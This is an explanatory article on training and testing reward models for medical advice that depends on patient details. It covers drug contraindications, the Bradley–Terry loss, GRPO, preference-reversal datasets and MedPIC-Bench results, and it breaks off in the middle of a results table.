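# Reward models for medical advice when the right answer depends on the patient

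## Why correct medical advice depends on the patient, and what a reward model is

A reward model scores answers to prompts. It learns how from examples of better and worse answers. Developers use its scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the answers people read, and to pick the best of several drafts from the policy. Training with a reward model became a standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022, and researchers now apply it to medical advice. The same advice can help one patient and harm another, so a useful score has to depend on the patient as well as the advice.

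"Ibuprofen 400 mg with food, up to three times a day, for a few days" is good advice for an otherwise healthy adult in pain after having a wisdom tooth pulled. Ibuprofen blocks cyclooxygenase, the enzyme the body uses to make prostaglandins, which cause much of the pain and swelling. For dental pain, 400 mg generally works better than a full dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen), the obvious alternative.

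Now suppose the patient has chronic kidney disease. Prostaglandins also hold open the small artery that carries blood into each of the kidney's filters, and damaged kidneys depend on this much more than healthy ones. When ibuprofen removes the prostaglandins, the artery narrows and filtration drops. The patient can retain salt, water and potassium, and develop acute kidney injury within days.

Ibuprofen can be dangerous for a patient who takes warfarin, even if their kidneys are healthy. Warfarin prevents clots by stopping the liver from finishing several of the proteins that clotting needs. Platelets also help stop bleeding by clumping together, and ibuprofen makes them less able to do this. It also reduces the prostaglandins that protect the stomach lining from acid. A patient taking both drugs is therefore more likely to get a bleeding ulcer and less able to stop the bleeding. The routine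 blood test for warfarin measures the clotting proteins but not how well platelets work, so the clinic may see nothing unusual.

For both of these patients, paracetamol is usually the better choice, although regular high doses can strengthen warfarin's effect. The wording of the two answers stays the same throughout, and only the patient profile changes. A patient profile is the set of facts about the patient that a model receives, such as age, diagnoses, medicines, allergies and kidney function. A preference reversal occurs when a change in one of those facts changes which of two fixed answers is better. Kidney disease and warfarin each cause one here because each is a contraindication, a patient fact that makes a treatment inadvisable.

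### How a patient fact changes the answer

Many medical rules depend on a threshold. Doctors summarise kidney function as the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), roughly how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute, scaled to a standard body size. In *Cardiovascular disease and risk management* (2025) and its companion chapters, the American Diabetes Association's Primary Care Advisory Group lists metformin, the usual first tablet for type 2 diabetes, as a first-line drug for people with kidney disease whose eGFR is at least 30. In the same group's chart for simplifying an older patient's insulin, doctors start metformin only if the eGFR is 45 or above. So at an eGFR of 38, metformin is a first-line drug for a patient with kidney disease, but a doctor simplifying an older patient's insulin would not start it. Statin recommendations depend on age. For people with diabetes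 who have not had heart disease, the group recommends a moderate-intensity statin from age 40 to 75, even without further risk factors. From 20 to 39, doctors consider a statin if there are further risk factors, and after 75 they weigh the benefits against the risks before starting one.

The threshold for using a drug can also depend on its purpose. SGLT2 inhibitors lower blood sugar and protect the kidneys. *Standards of Care in Diabetes* (2026), a slide deck from the drug maker Novo Nordisk, reproduces charts from the Association's 2026 standards. Under those standards, doctors can start an SGLT2 inhibitor at an eGFR of 20 or more, though it lowers sugar less well below 45. At an eGFR of 30, it is therefore a good way to protect the kidneys but a rather poor way to lower blood sugar. This is awkward for a model that learns from text, because "eGFR 44" and "eGFR 46" look almost identical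 but may call for different advice, while 46 and 90 look quite different but often call for the same advice.

Interactions between treatments can also make advice wrong for a patient. The standard example is warfarin with ibuprofen, either of which can be appropriate alone. Some interactions require three drugs. An ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug, relaxes the artery leading out of the kidney's filter. A diuretic reduces the volume of blood arriving, and ibuprofen narrows the artery leading in. Doctors often combine two of these without trouble, but all three together are a well-known cause of acute kidney injury, and a checker that only looks at pairs of drugs can underestimate the danger.

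The least obvious way a patient's circumstances can change the right advice is by changing the treatment goal. Suppose a patient with diabetes takes insulin and has an A1C of 7.8%, and the choice is between raising the dose and leaving it alone. (A1C is the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months.) The 2026 standards set an A1C goal below 7.0% for most adults, below 7.5% for healthy older adults and below 8.0% for older adults in complex or intermediate health. They set no A1C goal for adults with limited life expectancy. A typical 50-year-old at 7.8% is above goal, so raising the dose is suitable, but it would endanger an 84-year-old with several illnesses and failing memory, who already meets the goal for that group.

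The goal is looser because of hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can cause confusion or a bad fall in a frail person. The benefits of tight control take years to appear, and some people may never get them. *Progress in research on the association between glucose metabolism disorders* describes studies in which very strict control of type 2 diabetes in people at high cardiovascular risk failed to reduce major cardiovascular events and may have raised mortality, with hypoglycaemia suspected as an important cause. Age alone does not determine the right target. Tiwari, Loh and Aw (2026), in *Paradigm Shifts in Diabetes Management*, stress that it should depend on function, cognition, other illnesses and life expectancy. A model that had learned only that old patients need a loose target would be wrong about a fit 78-year-old. Blood pressure goals now also depend on the patient's health.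 Diabetes & Primary Care's *The 2026 ADA Standards of Care* (2025) gives a goal under 130/80 for most older adults with diabetes and under 140/90 for those in poor health.

A list of forbidden drugs would catch none of this, because the problem is the aim of the advice. Insulin is not contraindicated for the 84-year-old, who may well need it.

### Several illnesses at once

In a 2005 JAMA paper, Cynthia Boyd and colleagues applied the guideline for each disease to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, diabetes, hypertension and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. She would have been prescribed 12 drugs in 19 doses a day, and *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity* counts another 14 non-drug treatments. Some of the recommendations also conflicted. For example, *Developing clinical practice guidelines* notes that anti-inflammatory painkillers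 such as ibuprofen, taken for her osteoarthritis, could raise her blood pressure, and that hydrochlorothiazide, taken for her blood pressure, could raise her blood sugar.

Each guideline was reasonable for its own disease, but problems arise when the guidelines are combined. Twelve drugs make 66 pairs that might interact, and checking each drug against each of the five diseases adds another 60 checks, even without counting combinations of three. Guideline writers cannot solve this by listing every combination of diseases, since just 20 chronic conditions give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

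In practice, clinical guidelines have mostly covered patients with no more than one extra illness. *Canadian guidelines for clinical practice* covers 16 guidelines from 2004 to 2009. Fifteen had specific recommendations for patients with one comorbidity (an illness besides the one being treated), three had them for two comorbidities, and only the guideline on chronic kidney disease had them for more than two. Those figures are old, and *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?* notes that multimorbidity now has its own guidelines. But evidence for patients with several illnesses has long been limited, because drug trials tend to exclude them. In one analysis of cancer drug trials, cited in *Multiple diseases and polypharmacy in the elderly*, 9% of participants were over 75, compared with 31% of cancer patients in the United States.

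Someone labelling answers for training data can often look up whether an answer is right for a patient with one disease. If the patient has five, the labeller has to make a judgement, and two competent doctors may well disagree.

Some of the facts that change an answer concern the patient's life rather than their medical condition. Saul Weiner and Alan Schwartz, who study how doctors make decisions, use the term "contextual error" for a plan of care that follows the textbook but overlooks the patient's circumstances. For example, a patient loses their job, can no longer afford their asthma drug and gets worse, and the doctor prescribes a stronger drug. For a 2010 study in Annals of Internal Medicine, Weiner, Schwartz and their colleagues sent actors posing as patients, unannounced, to 111 doctors. The doctors followed up 51% of the actors' hints about their circumstances and 63% of their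 medical hints. In uncomplicated visits, the doctors gave error-free care 73% of the time. That fell to 38% when there was a medical complication, 22% when the complication was in the patient's circumstances, and 9% when there was one of each. Even experienced physicians, whose judgements a reward model may learn from, often miss facts that should change their advice.

Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, apply the term to medical AI and broaden it. They define a contextual error as an output that looks appropriate on the medical record but is flawed because some context is missing or misunderstood, such as a comorbidity, a hospital's local practice or the population it serves. They point to two common causes. Developers train a model in one setting and use it in another, or they train it on general literature and benchmark questions that lack the complications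 of real care. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't report an error rate. Li, Reis and colleagues also concede that nobody can train a model on every combination of specialty, population and workflow. Guideline writers have the same problem, because there are too many combinations to cover.

Geriatricians have written at least part of this knowledge down as explicit conditions. In 1991, Mark Beers drew up a list of drugs that older people in nursing homes should avoid (Firebaugh, 2026, *Medications-Beers Criteria*). The American Geriatrics Society has maintained the list since 2011, and the current version covers nearly 100 drugs or drug classes for people aged 65 and over. According to *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®* (2023), older adults should typically avoid these drugs either in most circumstances or in specific situations, such as with certain diseases.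 Separate sections cover interactions between a drug and a disease and between two drugs. For instance, the list includes ibuprofen and related drugs among those to avoid when kidney function is very low. Each rule depends on a condition in the patient profile, and if that condition is removed, the warning should be removed too. The Society calls the drugs "potentially inappropriate", which leaves room for a doctor to prescribe one anyway.

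The 2023 edition appears to be the latest. PharMerica's *Marking 35 Years of the Beers Criteria* (2026), from a pharmacy company, says an update was scheduled for 2026. But Levine's October article, *¿Estás tomando demasiados medicamentos?* (2026), mentions nothing newer than the list of safer alternatives that the Society published in 2025. Michael Steinman, who co-chaired the panel behind that list, told Levine that doctors often know a drug is a bad idea for an older patient but are unsure what to recommend instead. For insomnia, the list's suggestions include cognitive behavioural therapy and, for short-term use, ramelteon or low-dose doxepin. Ranking two answers also requires this kind of information, because knowing what to avoid does not tell you which of the remaining options is better.

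### How a reward model learns

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Engineers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then feed in a prompt (here the question plus the patient profile) followed by an answer. We write r(x, y) for the model's output for prompt x and answer y.

The training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. People find it easier to compare two answers than to give each an absolute mark, which is the main reason for using pairs. To get from comparisons to scores, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

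P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to one. Training then adjusts the model so that the labelled winners become probable, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

Suppose the model scores the ibuprofen answer 1.2 and the paracetamol answer 0.2 for the healthy dental patient, and the label favours ibuprofen. The gap, which is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, is 1.0, so σ(1.0) is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. For the patient on warfarin, the label favours paracetamol, but the model does not account for the warfarin and gives the same two scores. The gap is now −1.0, σ(−1.0) is about 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31. The correction to the gap is proportional to 1 − σ, which is about 0.27 for the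 healthy patient and 0.73 for the patient on warfarin, so the correction is nearly three times as large when the model ranks the answers wrongly.

That push only helps if such patients appear often enough in the training data. Suppose that ibuprofen is the better answer in 95 of every 100 training pairs, and that in the other 5 the patient takes warfarin and paracetamol is better. A model that ignores the profile minimises its average loss by always scoring ibuprofen about 2.9 higher than paracetamol, where σ equals 0.95. That loss is about 0.20, far below the 0.69 it would get by giving both answers equal probability. The model agrees with 95% of the labels but prefers the wrong answer for every warfarin patient.

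The result is different if the data consist of counterfactual pairs, in which two cases are the same except for one controlled change in the patient's details. Here, half the cases mention warfarin and half do not. A model that ignores the profile cannot get its average loss below 0.69, so a model must use the fact about warfarin to do better. This is a toy calculation, and real data contain many facts and many answers, but it shows why a reward model may learn very little about unusual patients from a large collection of ordinary preferences.

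The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers for the same patient, so adding 5 to every score for one patient doesn't change it. If one patient's answer scores 1.2 and another's scores 0.4, that therefore doesn't mean the first patient got better advice. It is safer to judge a reward model by how it ranks answers for the same patient.

### From scores to a policy

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way to train a policy on such scores. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a reward, and the method compares the rewards with one another:

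advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Four answers with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the words of the top answer more probable and the words of the bottom answer less probable. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. GRPO uses the group's mean as its estimate of the expected reward, whereas PPO, an older method, needs an additional network to estimate it.

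If the answer with a reward of 2 recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, the policy will learn to recommend it. Dividing by the standard deviation creates a less visible problem. Suppose the scorer doesn't account for the warfarin, so safe and unsafe answers get almost the same reward, and small differences in tone produce rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. The advantages are again 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so GRPO trains the policy on these differences in tone as strongly as it would on large differences in reward. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that patient.

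GRPO can use rewards from any source, including a reward model that scores whole answers. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, so it can give a low score to the step where a draft fails to account for the warfarin, even if the final answer happens to be safe. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade answers. It has not been trained specifically as a scorer, and its verdict can change with the wording of the prompt.

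A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as five points for advising this patient against ibuprofen and two for explaining why. A person or an AI judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. A rule-based reward uses code, without a learned scorer, to check the answer against a known correct label or rule. It might give 1 if the answer flags the interaction and 0 if it doesn't. The code applies the rule the same way every time, but the profile and the answer must be in a form it can read, and the rule itself must be right. These signals fail in different ways, so a good result for an AI judge is only weak evidence that a reward model will do well.

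### Context-sensitive correctness

All of them can face the same test. Take two fixed answers and two patient profiles that differ in one fact. Context-sensitive correctness consists of two requirements:

1. If the fact is relevant, meaning that it changes which answer is better, the ranking of the answers changes with it.
2. If the fact is irrelevant, the ranking stays put.

The score gap r(x, A) − r(x, B) should change sign when warfarin is added to the dental patient's profile, but not when we add that the patient is left-handed. The size of the gap may vary a little in both cases. Whether a fact is relevant also depends on the answers being compared. Taking warfarin determines whether ibuprofen or paracetamol is the better recommendation, but it doesn't affect whether a clear explanation of how to book a follow-up visit is better than a muddled one. Medical opinion about which facts are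 relevant also changes. Doctors used to adjust eGFR for race, but the equation that the Primary Care Advisory Group recommends leaves race out.

A scorer can easily meet one requirement by failing the other. If it ignores the patient's profile, its ranking never changes, so it rightly disregards left-handedness but wrongly favours ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin. If it marks down ibuprofen whenever the profile mentions a medical history, it protects the patient on warfarin but also steers a healthy adult who once broke a wrist towards the weaker painkiller.

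## Preference reversals: testing whether general reward models use the context they are given

A scorer that ignores the patient profile ranks the same two answers in the same order for every patient. In a preference reversal, that order is correct for one patient and wrong for the other, so the scorer gets exactly 50% on a test made up only of reversals, leaving ties aside.

On ordinary data the same scorer can be highly accurate overall, as in the earlier example, where it was right for 95% of patients but wrong for every patient on warfarin. It scores higher overall than a far more useful scorer that ranks the answers correctly for 94% of each group. Overall accuracy on such data is almost useless for judging how a scorer performs on the patients for whom the profile matters, so a test has to report results on the reversals separately.

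It also helps to count a reversal as a success only when both rankings are right. A scorer that ignores the profile then gets 0% and one that guesses at random gets 25%, whereas both would get 50% if the rankings were scored separately. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI assistants use remembered preferences, also assesses success jointly across two situations. The assistant sees the same four replies in both, but a stored preference should guide its choice in only one.

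### What the training pairs have to contain

Ordinary preference data do little to train a reward model to use the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that different examples in these datasets typically contain different pairs of answers. Training can therefore lower the Bradley–Terry loss by using features of the answers alone to widen the score gap within each pair. They used a released reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, to rescore pairs from its own training data under prompts drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. The score gaps still centred on their original values, even though the answers no longer matched the questions.

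If a counterfactual pair changes the patient's profile and flips the label but keeps the same two answers, a reward model can't predict both labels from the answers alone. The data also need control pairs, where the profile changes but the label doesn't. Without controls, a model could learn to prefer paracetamol over ibuprofen whenever the profile lists another drug. For a patient on warfarin, a good control is a patient on levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone with no important ibuprofen interaction, with the drug's name in the same place in the profile.

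Adding pairs with flipped labels can make a reward model worse if the flips follow a simple pattern. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues copied a random half of the pairs in a general preference dataset, reversed the labels on the copies, and added one sentence to each copy's prompt. The sentence asked for the shortest possible answer if people had preferred the longer one, and for the longest possible answer otherwise. A model with about a billion parameters scored 52.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, after training on the original pairs, and 46.4 after training on the originals and copies together. The label of every copy could be worked out from the added sentence and the lengths of the two answers. The model learned this rule more easily than the original preferences, and ended up favouring the answers people had rejected. The researchers recovered most of the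 loss, reaching 51.6, by estimating how much of the score gap in each pair came from the answers alone and leaving the pairs where that part was large until later in training.

In a medical version of this, if the more cautious answer wins in every added reversal, a model can fit them all by preferring caution. Some reversals should therefore make the less cautious answer the better one. For example, adding that a 78-year-old with an A1C of 7.8% is fit and independent favours raising the insulin dose.

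### The 2024 reversal datasets

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built reversal datasets in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. By their account, no open preference data existed at the time in which the context largely determined the label. The models they tested are now old, so the scores are outdated, but the method is still a useful template.

Two people who label the same pair of answers agree only about 65% of the time, partly because the prompt leaves out facts that would determine which answer is better. For instance, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. To address this ambiguity, Pitis and colleagues propose splitting the judgement into two steps, first choosing a context and then deciding which answer is better in that context.

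The split gives a bound on the model's error. Write Δ for the true difference in value between two answers and Δ̂ for the difference in the model's scores. If the true context is c and the model assumes ĉ, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term is the model's error when it judges in the true context. The second is how far its score gap moves because it assumed the wrong one. (The proof adds and subtracts Δ̂_c and applies the triangle inequality. When several contexts are possible, a similar bound weights the terms by how likely each context is and how badly the model misjudges that likelihood.)

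Suppose the true gap between ibuprofen and paracetamol for a patient on warfarin is −3. The model would give −1 if it took the warfarin into account, but it assumes a healthy patient and gives +1. Both terms are 2, so the total error is 4, the largest the bound allows. If the profile mentions the warfarin and the model uses that information, the second term disappears. The datasets test the remaining term, which reflects whether the model can judge correctly in a context it has.

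To build the preference reversals, Pitis and colleagues began with about 42,000 prompts from an existing collection, after removing those with an explicitly correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote two criteria for each prompt and two good answers, one better under each criterion. The instructions ruled out criteria that were direct opposites, such as "short" and "detailed". For an essay prompt on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion favours nutritional and historical facts, and the other favours the economic effects on the food industry. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote short scenarios that implied each criterion without stating it, such as one about a student working on a nutrition project. After several rounds of filtering by the same model, 10,167 reversals remained for training and 1,000 for testing. In a blind check of 100 items from each version, the researchers' own choices matched the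 labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

They tested eight existing models: two ordinary reward models, one evaluator trained to apply criteria, and five general language models acting as AI judges. They then fine-tuned one of the reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral RM. The table shows the accuracy of some of these models in per cent. The last column is from a further test, in which GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the test set to suit five invented users and each model received a description of the user.

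| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM, before fine-tuning | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| Mistral RM, after fine-tuning | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 73.8 |

Without context the models score about 50%, as they should. With context they do much better, but accuracy falls as the context gets less direct. A criterion makes the better answer almost explicit, while a profile only describes a person, so the model must infer which answer suits them. Patient profiles are more like the latter. Some of the drop may come from noisy labels, though, since GPT-4 Turbo matched its own earlier profile-based choices only 73.8% of the time when it scored the answers one by one.

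The fine-tuning mixture contained about 20,000 reversal examples and 13,333 ordinary preference pairs with a bland context attached. For each reversal, the researchers randomly drew one side from the criteria version and one from the scenario version, so the model wasn't always trained on both labels for the same two answers. Across the whole dataset, the answers alone must not predict the label. Including both sides of every reversal is the surest way to ensure this, and the random draw is slightly less strict.

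A comparison run shows that attaching context to the training data isn't enough to make a reward model use it. Pitis and colleagues also trained Mistral RM on 40,000 examples from a collection that comes with criteria. Models can get most of the collection's companion test set right without those criteria. On Multifaceted Bench, a separate test where context decides the answer, this training lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 64.1%, while training on the smaller mixture with reversals raised it from 67.9% to 78.7%.

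Even so, the fine-tuned model did poorly in contexts unlike those in its training. When the prompt asked for bad answers as examples of what to avoid, a good scorer should have disagreed with most of the usual human preferences. On a sample of real chatbot conversations, the model still agreed with 51.8% of those preferences, down from 64.8% before fine-tuning.

### Reversing the labels in a user's history

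A personalised reward model is meant to score answers as one particular user would. Developers usually build one by putting some of that user's past choices in the prompt, with each answer marked "chosen" or "rejected". In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models learn from those labels. They swapped the labels in the history and left the text unchanged. They kept a swap only if, for the current question, every simulated user who fitted the new history would prefer the other answer. On average, only 14.05% of the predictions that were correct before the swap changed after it.

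The models did use the history. On one dataset, a model's accuracy on its training examples was 97.06% with the history and 48.44% without it, but only 53.33% on new questions. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. So if a medical reward model gets worse when developers delete the patient profile, that doesn't show that it was using the right facts. Changing one fact in the profile is a much better test.

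Explicitly instructing the model to study the labels didn't reliably help either. It raised the flip rate from 6.83% to 8.98% on one dataset but cut it from 20.82% to 8.17% on another.

What did work was test-time training, which adjusts some of the model's weights for each user before it scores anything. For each past choice, the method takes the model's internal activations at the end of the chosen answer, k⁺, and of the rejected answer, k⁻. It then updates a weight matrix W, in every sixth layer, by

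W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where η sets the size of the step and v is a direction derived from the layer that outputs the score. A new answer whose activations resemble k⁺ gets a push towards a higher score, and one that resembles k⁻ gets a push towards a lower score. The history can then drop out of the prompt, which made scoring 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

Swapping the labels changes the sign of k⁺ − k⁻. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single layer block, this exactly reverses the history's effect on the score gap. The same answer can still win, however. If the gap is 0.5 before the update and the history adds 0.3, swapping the labels makes the gap 0.2 instead of 0.8, which still favors the same answer. In practice, the flip rate rose to 77.81%.

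Accuracy also rose, though unevenly. With the smaller of two base models, test-time training raised it from 53.33% to 75.40% on a dataset with two types of user, from 60.46% to 64.00% with four types, and from 51.05% to 61.27% on a set with 120 simulated users. The best competing method reached 69.55% with two types of user.

Both base models were small, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may well use labelled examples better. The training method also needs past comparisons from the same person. Patients have diagnoses and drug lists instead, so the label-reversal test is easier to apply in medicine than the training method.

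### Do newer and larger models read the prompt?

General reward models use the context they are given, but not reliably. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models and AI judges, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in a set differ in style, and each is the best of the four for its own prompt. A scorer that ignores the prompt gets 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and picks the best of the four 25% of the time. The top results on these two measures were 69.97% and 49.27%.

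Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every prompt as controls, since rewording a prompt should not change the ranking. The reward model with the best pairwise accuracy, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave the same full ranking for all three wordings 57.95% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that ranked all four answers at once, was almost as accurate on pairs (69.77%) but gave a stable ranking only 16.34% of the time. This measure is strict, since any single swap counts as a failure. A scorer that ignored the prompt would get 100% on it, so stability means little without the accuracy figure.

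AI judges are especially error-prone when the context conflicts with their default preferences. *Omni-Reward* (2025) recorded which answer each judge preferred when given no criterion, then supplied one. Where the criterion conflicted with the judge's preference, average accuracy dropped by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. A judge that usually favours ibuprofen faces the same kind of conflict when it assesses advice for the patient on warfarin.

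Mathematics is closer to medicine because its questions have right answers. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had reward models pick the best of several solutions, then deleted the question and had them pick again. With 16 solutions per question, a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model's picks were correct 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% without it, averaged over four benchmarks. Accuracy without any selection was 64.4%, so selection added only 2.1 percentage points even with the question. In a set-up with more room for improvement, selecting among eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2% with the question and to 32.2% without it.

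These models do make some use of the question. When Xu and colleagues substituted a question from a different problem, accuracy in the second set-up fell to 24.0%, slightly worse than with no selection. Changing the numbers in a question also changed the scores a lot. This is probably because a worked solution repeats most of the problem, so a scorer can do without the question but can still detect a mismatch between the two. A medical answer that begins "Because you take warfarin" similarly repeats part of the patient's profile. Test answers should leave the patient's details out, because otherwise a scorer can pass without using the profile.

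Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, offer further evidence that reward models' scores depend on the prompt. They compared the models' average score for each prompt with the average human rating of the same answers. The correlation across prompts was between 0.40 and 0.58, but it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when one fixed instruction replaced every prompt. However, this comparison measures whether models give higher average scores to prompts with better answers overall, so a model could do well on it and still fail every preference reversal.

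### How far this carries over to medicine

None of these datasets tests medical advice that depends on a patient. Apart from the mathematics problems, they mostly concern tastes and instructions, and Pitis and colleagues deliberately removed prompts with a correct answer. A scorer that ignores the profile would still get half of any set of reversals right in medicine, as in any other subject, but the accuracy figures from these datasets are a much weaker guide to performance on medical advice.

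Medicine is harder in one respect, because the model has to work out why the context matters. A request for economic arguments states what to look for, but the word "warfarin" helps only if the model connects it with bleeding and ibuprofen. A model that fails may lack the medical knowledge or may have it and not apply it, and these problems need different remedies. Medicine may also be easier in some cases, because a clear contraindication leaves less room for disagreement than a preference about essays. That advantage shrinks for patients with several illnesses, where competent doctors also disagree.

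The bigger difference is how often exceptions occur. In the reversal datasets, each of the two answers is the better one half the time. Suppose a medical scorer did about as well as the fine-tuned Mistral model did on scenarios, ranking the answers correctly for 96% of patients on warfarin and 96% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of them on warfarin, it would correctly steer 48 of the 50 from ibuprofen to paracetamol, but it would also steer 38 of the other 950 there unnecessarily. So 44% of the patients it steered to paracetamol would not have needed the change. Balanced reversals train a model to make exceptions, but developers also need many ordinary patients and controls to measure how often it makes them wrongly.

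Medical exceptions also have less in common with each other than personal tastes do. A model that can follow one written criterion has a fair chance of following a new one, because the criterion states what to prefer. But a model that has learned the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin may still miss the one between ibuprofen and lithium, a psychiatric drug that ibuprofen can raise to toxic levels. Testing only on new patients who take warfarin would not reveal this, so some interactions should appear in the test but not in the training data.

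## Paired patients: whether models withdraw a drug warning that no longer applies

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a medical version of the reversal test. It introduces MedPIC-Bench, a set of 467 multiple-choice questions about drug safety. Some of the questions form counterfactual pairs, in which a warning applies in one case and not in the other. The researchers tested 28 language models on these questions. None was a reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence about how reward models score answers.

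### From recommendation to question

Hou and colleagues started from published recommendations in the Beers Criteria for older adults, a similar list for children, and American and Australian sources on drugs in pregnancy. They kept only recommendations that depend on an explicit patient fact. A language model drafted a structured record of each one, giving the drug or drug class, the population, the relevant fact, the recommended action and any exceptions. People then checked every field against the source. The action has its own field because a model can get the drug right but the instruction wrong, such as "avoid" instead of "reduce the dose".

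Ordinary scripts turned the checked records into questions. In the 284 fixed-case questions, the model gets one patient and has to apply the right recommendation. For the 183 counterfactual questions, the scripts changed a fact about the patient, such as age, pregnancy, kidney function or the reason for treatment. Within each pair, they kept the question and the drug options the same, and changed as few other details as possible. The right answer changes from one or more drugs to "none of the above", or from one set of drugs to another.

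The conditions can be complicated. In three fixed-case questions from *MedPIC Bench*, the released dataset, a 79-year-old man with a history of falls needs pain relief. He should avoid the opioid oxycodone if the pain comes from chronic osteoarthritis. If he has just broken a rib and the pain is severe, oxycodone is acceptable. If he has the broken rib but is also delirious, he should avoid oxycodone, because the exception for severe acute pain applies to the rule about falls but not to the rule about delirium.

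Experts reviewed every question for agreement with the source, complete answers, sound wrong options and a valid contrast within each pair. They initially agreed on whether a question was valid 85.3% of the time, and the team dropped questions that discussion couldn't settle. Some errors seem to remain. The answer key flags dextromethorphan-quinidine, a drug for uncontrollable laughing or crying, for a 71-year-old man with a weakly pumping heart, but not for an 82-year-old woman with the same condition. It also flags pioglitazone, a diabetes drug that can worsen heart failure, for a woman with no heart failure. A model gets credit only if its selections match the answer key exactly, so a model that applies the rule correctly can be marked wrong on such questions.

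### The tramadol question

Tramadol is an opioid painkiller that leaves the body largely through the kidneys. If they work badly, the drug and its active breakdown product build up and can cause seizures or dangerously slow breathing. One rule in the benchmark is therefore to reduce the dose of immediate-release tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. (Creatinine clearance is another estimate of kidney filtration, which drug labels often use instead of eGFR.)

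The patient in this question is a 73-year-old man with chronic back pain and a clearance of 52. The model has to pick the painkillers that need a lower dose because of his kidney function. The options are acetaminophen, codeine, hydrocodone, immediate-release tramadol and "none of the above". His clearance is well above 30, so the answer is "none of the above".

The response from Lingshu-32B, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, gave the clearance as 52 and at first identified "none of the above" as correct. It then included the claim that patients with moderate kidney impairment need less tramadol, to avoid accumulation, and ended with tramadol as the final answer. Accumulation is a real concern, but under this rule it applies to patients with much worse kidney function. A careful doctor might start any 73-year-old on a low dose of an opioid, but because of age rather than a clearance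 of 52.

This kind of mistake was common. Hou and colleagues examined the responses in which models wrongly kept a warning or otherwise failed a question that required withdrawing one. The models mentioned the changed fact in 85.6% of these responses, and in 69.8% they still selected the same drugs as before. A response can mention a fact just by restating the case, but this finding still makes it unlikely that the models overlooked it. It is also a good reason not to trust an explanation merely because it cites the right patient details.

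### Raising a warning and withdrawing it

Average accuracy was 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the counterfactual cases, and all 28 models did worse on the counterfactual cases. The 18.5-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of 12.6 to 24.0 points.

That gap is hard to interpret. Each model answered every question separately, without knowing which ones formed a pair, so a counterfactual question looked like any other. Part of the gap may come from easier fixed cases. In one, an 81-year-old man has no delirium, and the drugs on offer are atorvastatin, acetaminophen, metformin and lisinopril. A model can answer "none of the above" without withdrawing any warning, because the list doesn't include the sedatives that would be dangerous in delirium.

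The comparison within the counterfactual questions is more informative. Models averaged 57.7% when the changed fact required them to raise a warning and 37.1% when it required them to withdraw one. The table gives some models' results in per cent.

| Model | Fixed cases | Counterfactual | Raising | Withdrawing | Both in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 | 77.9 | 48.3 |
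| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
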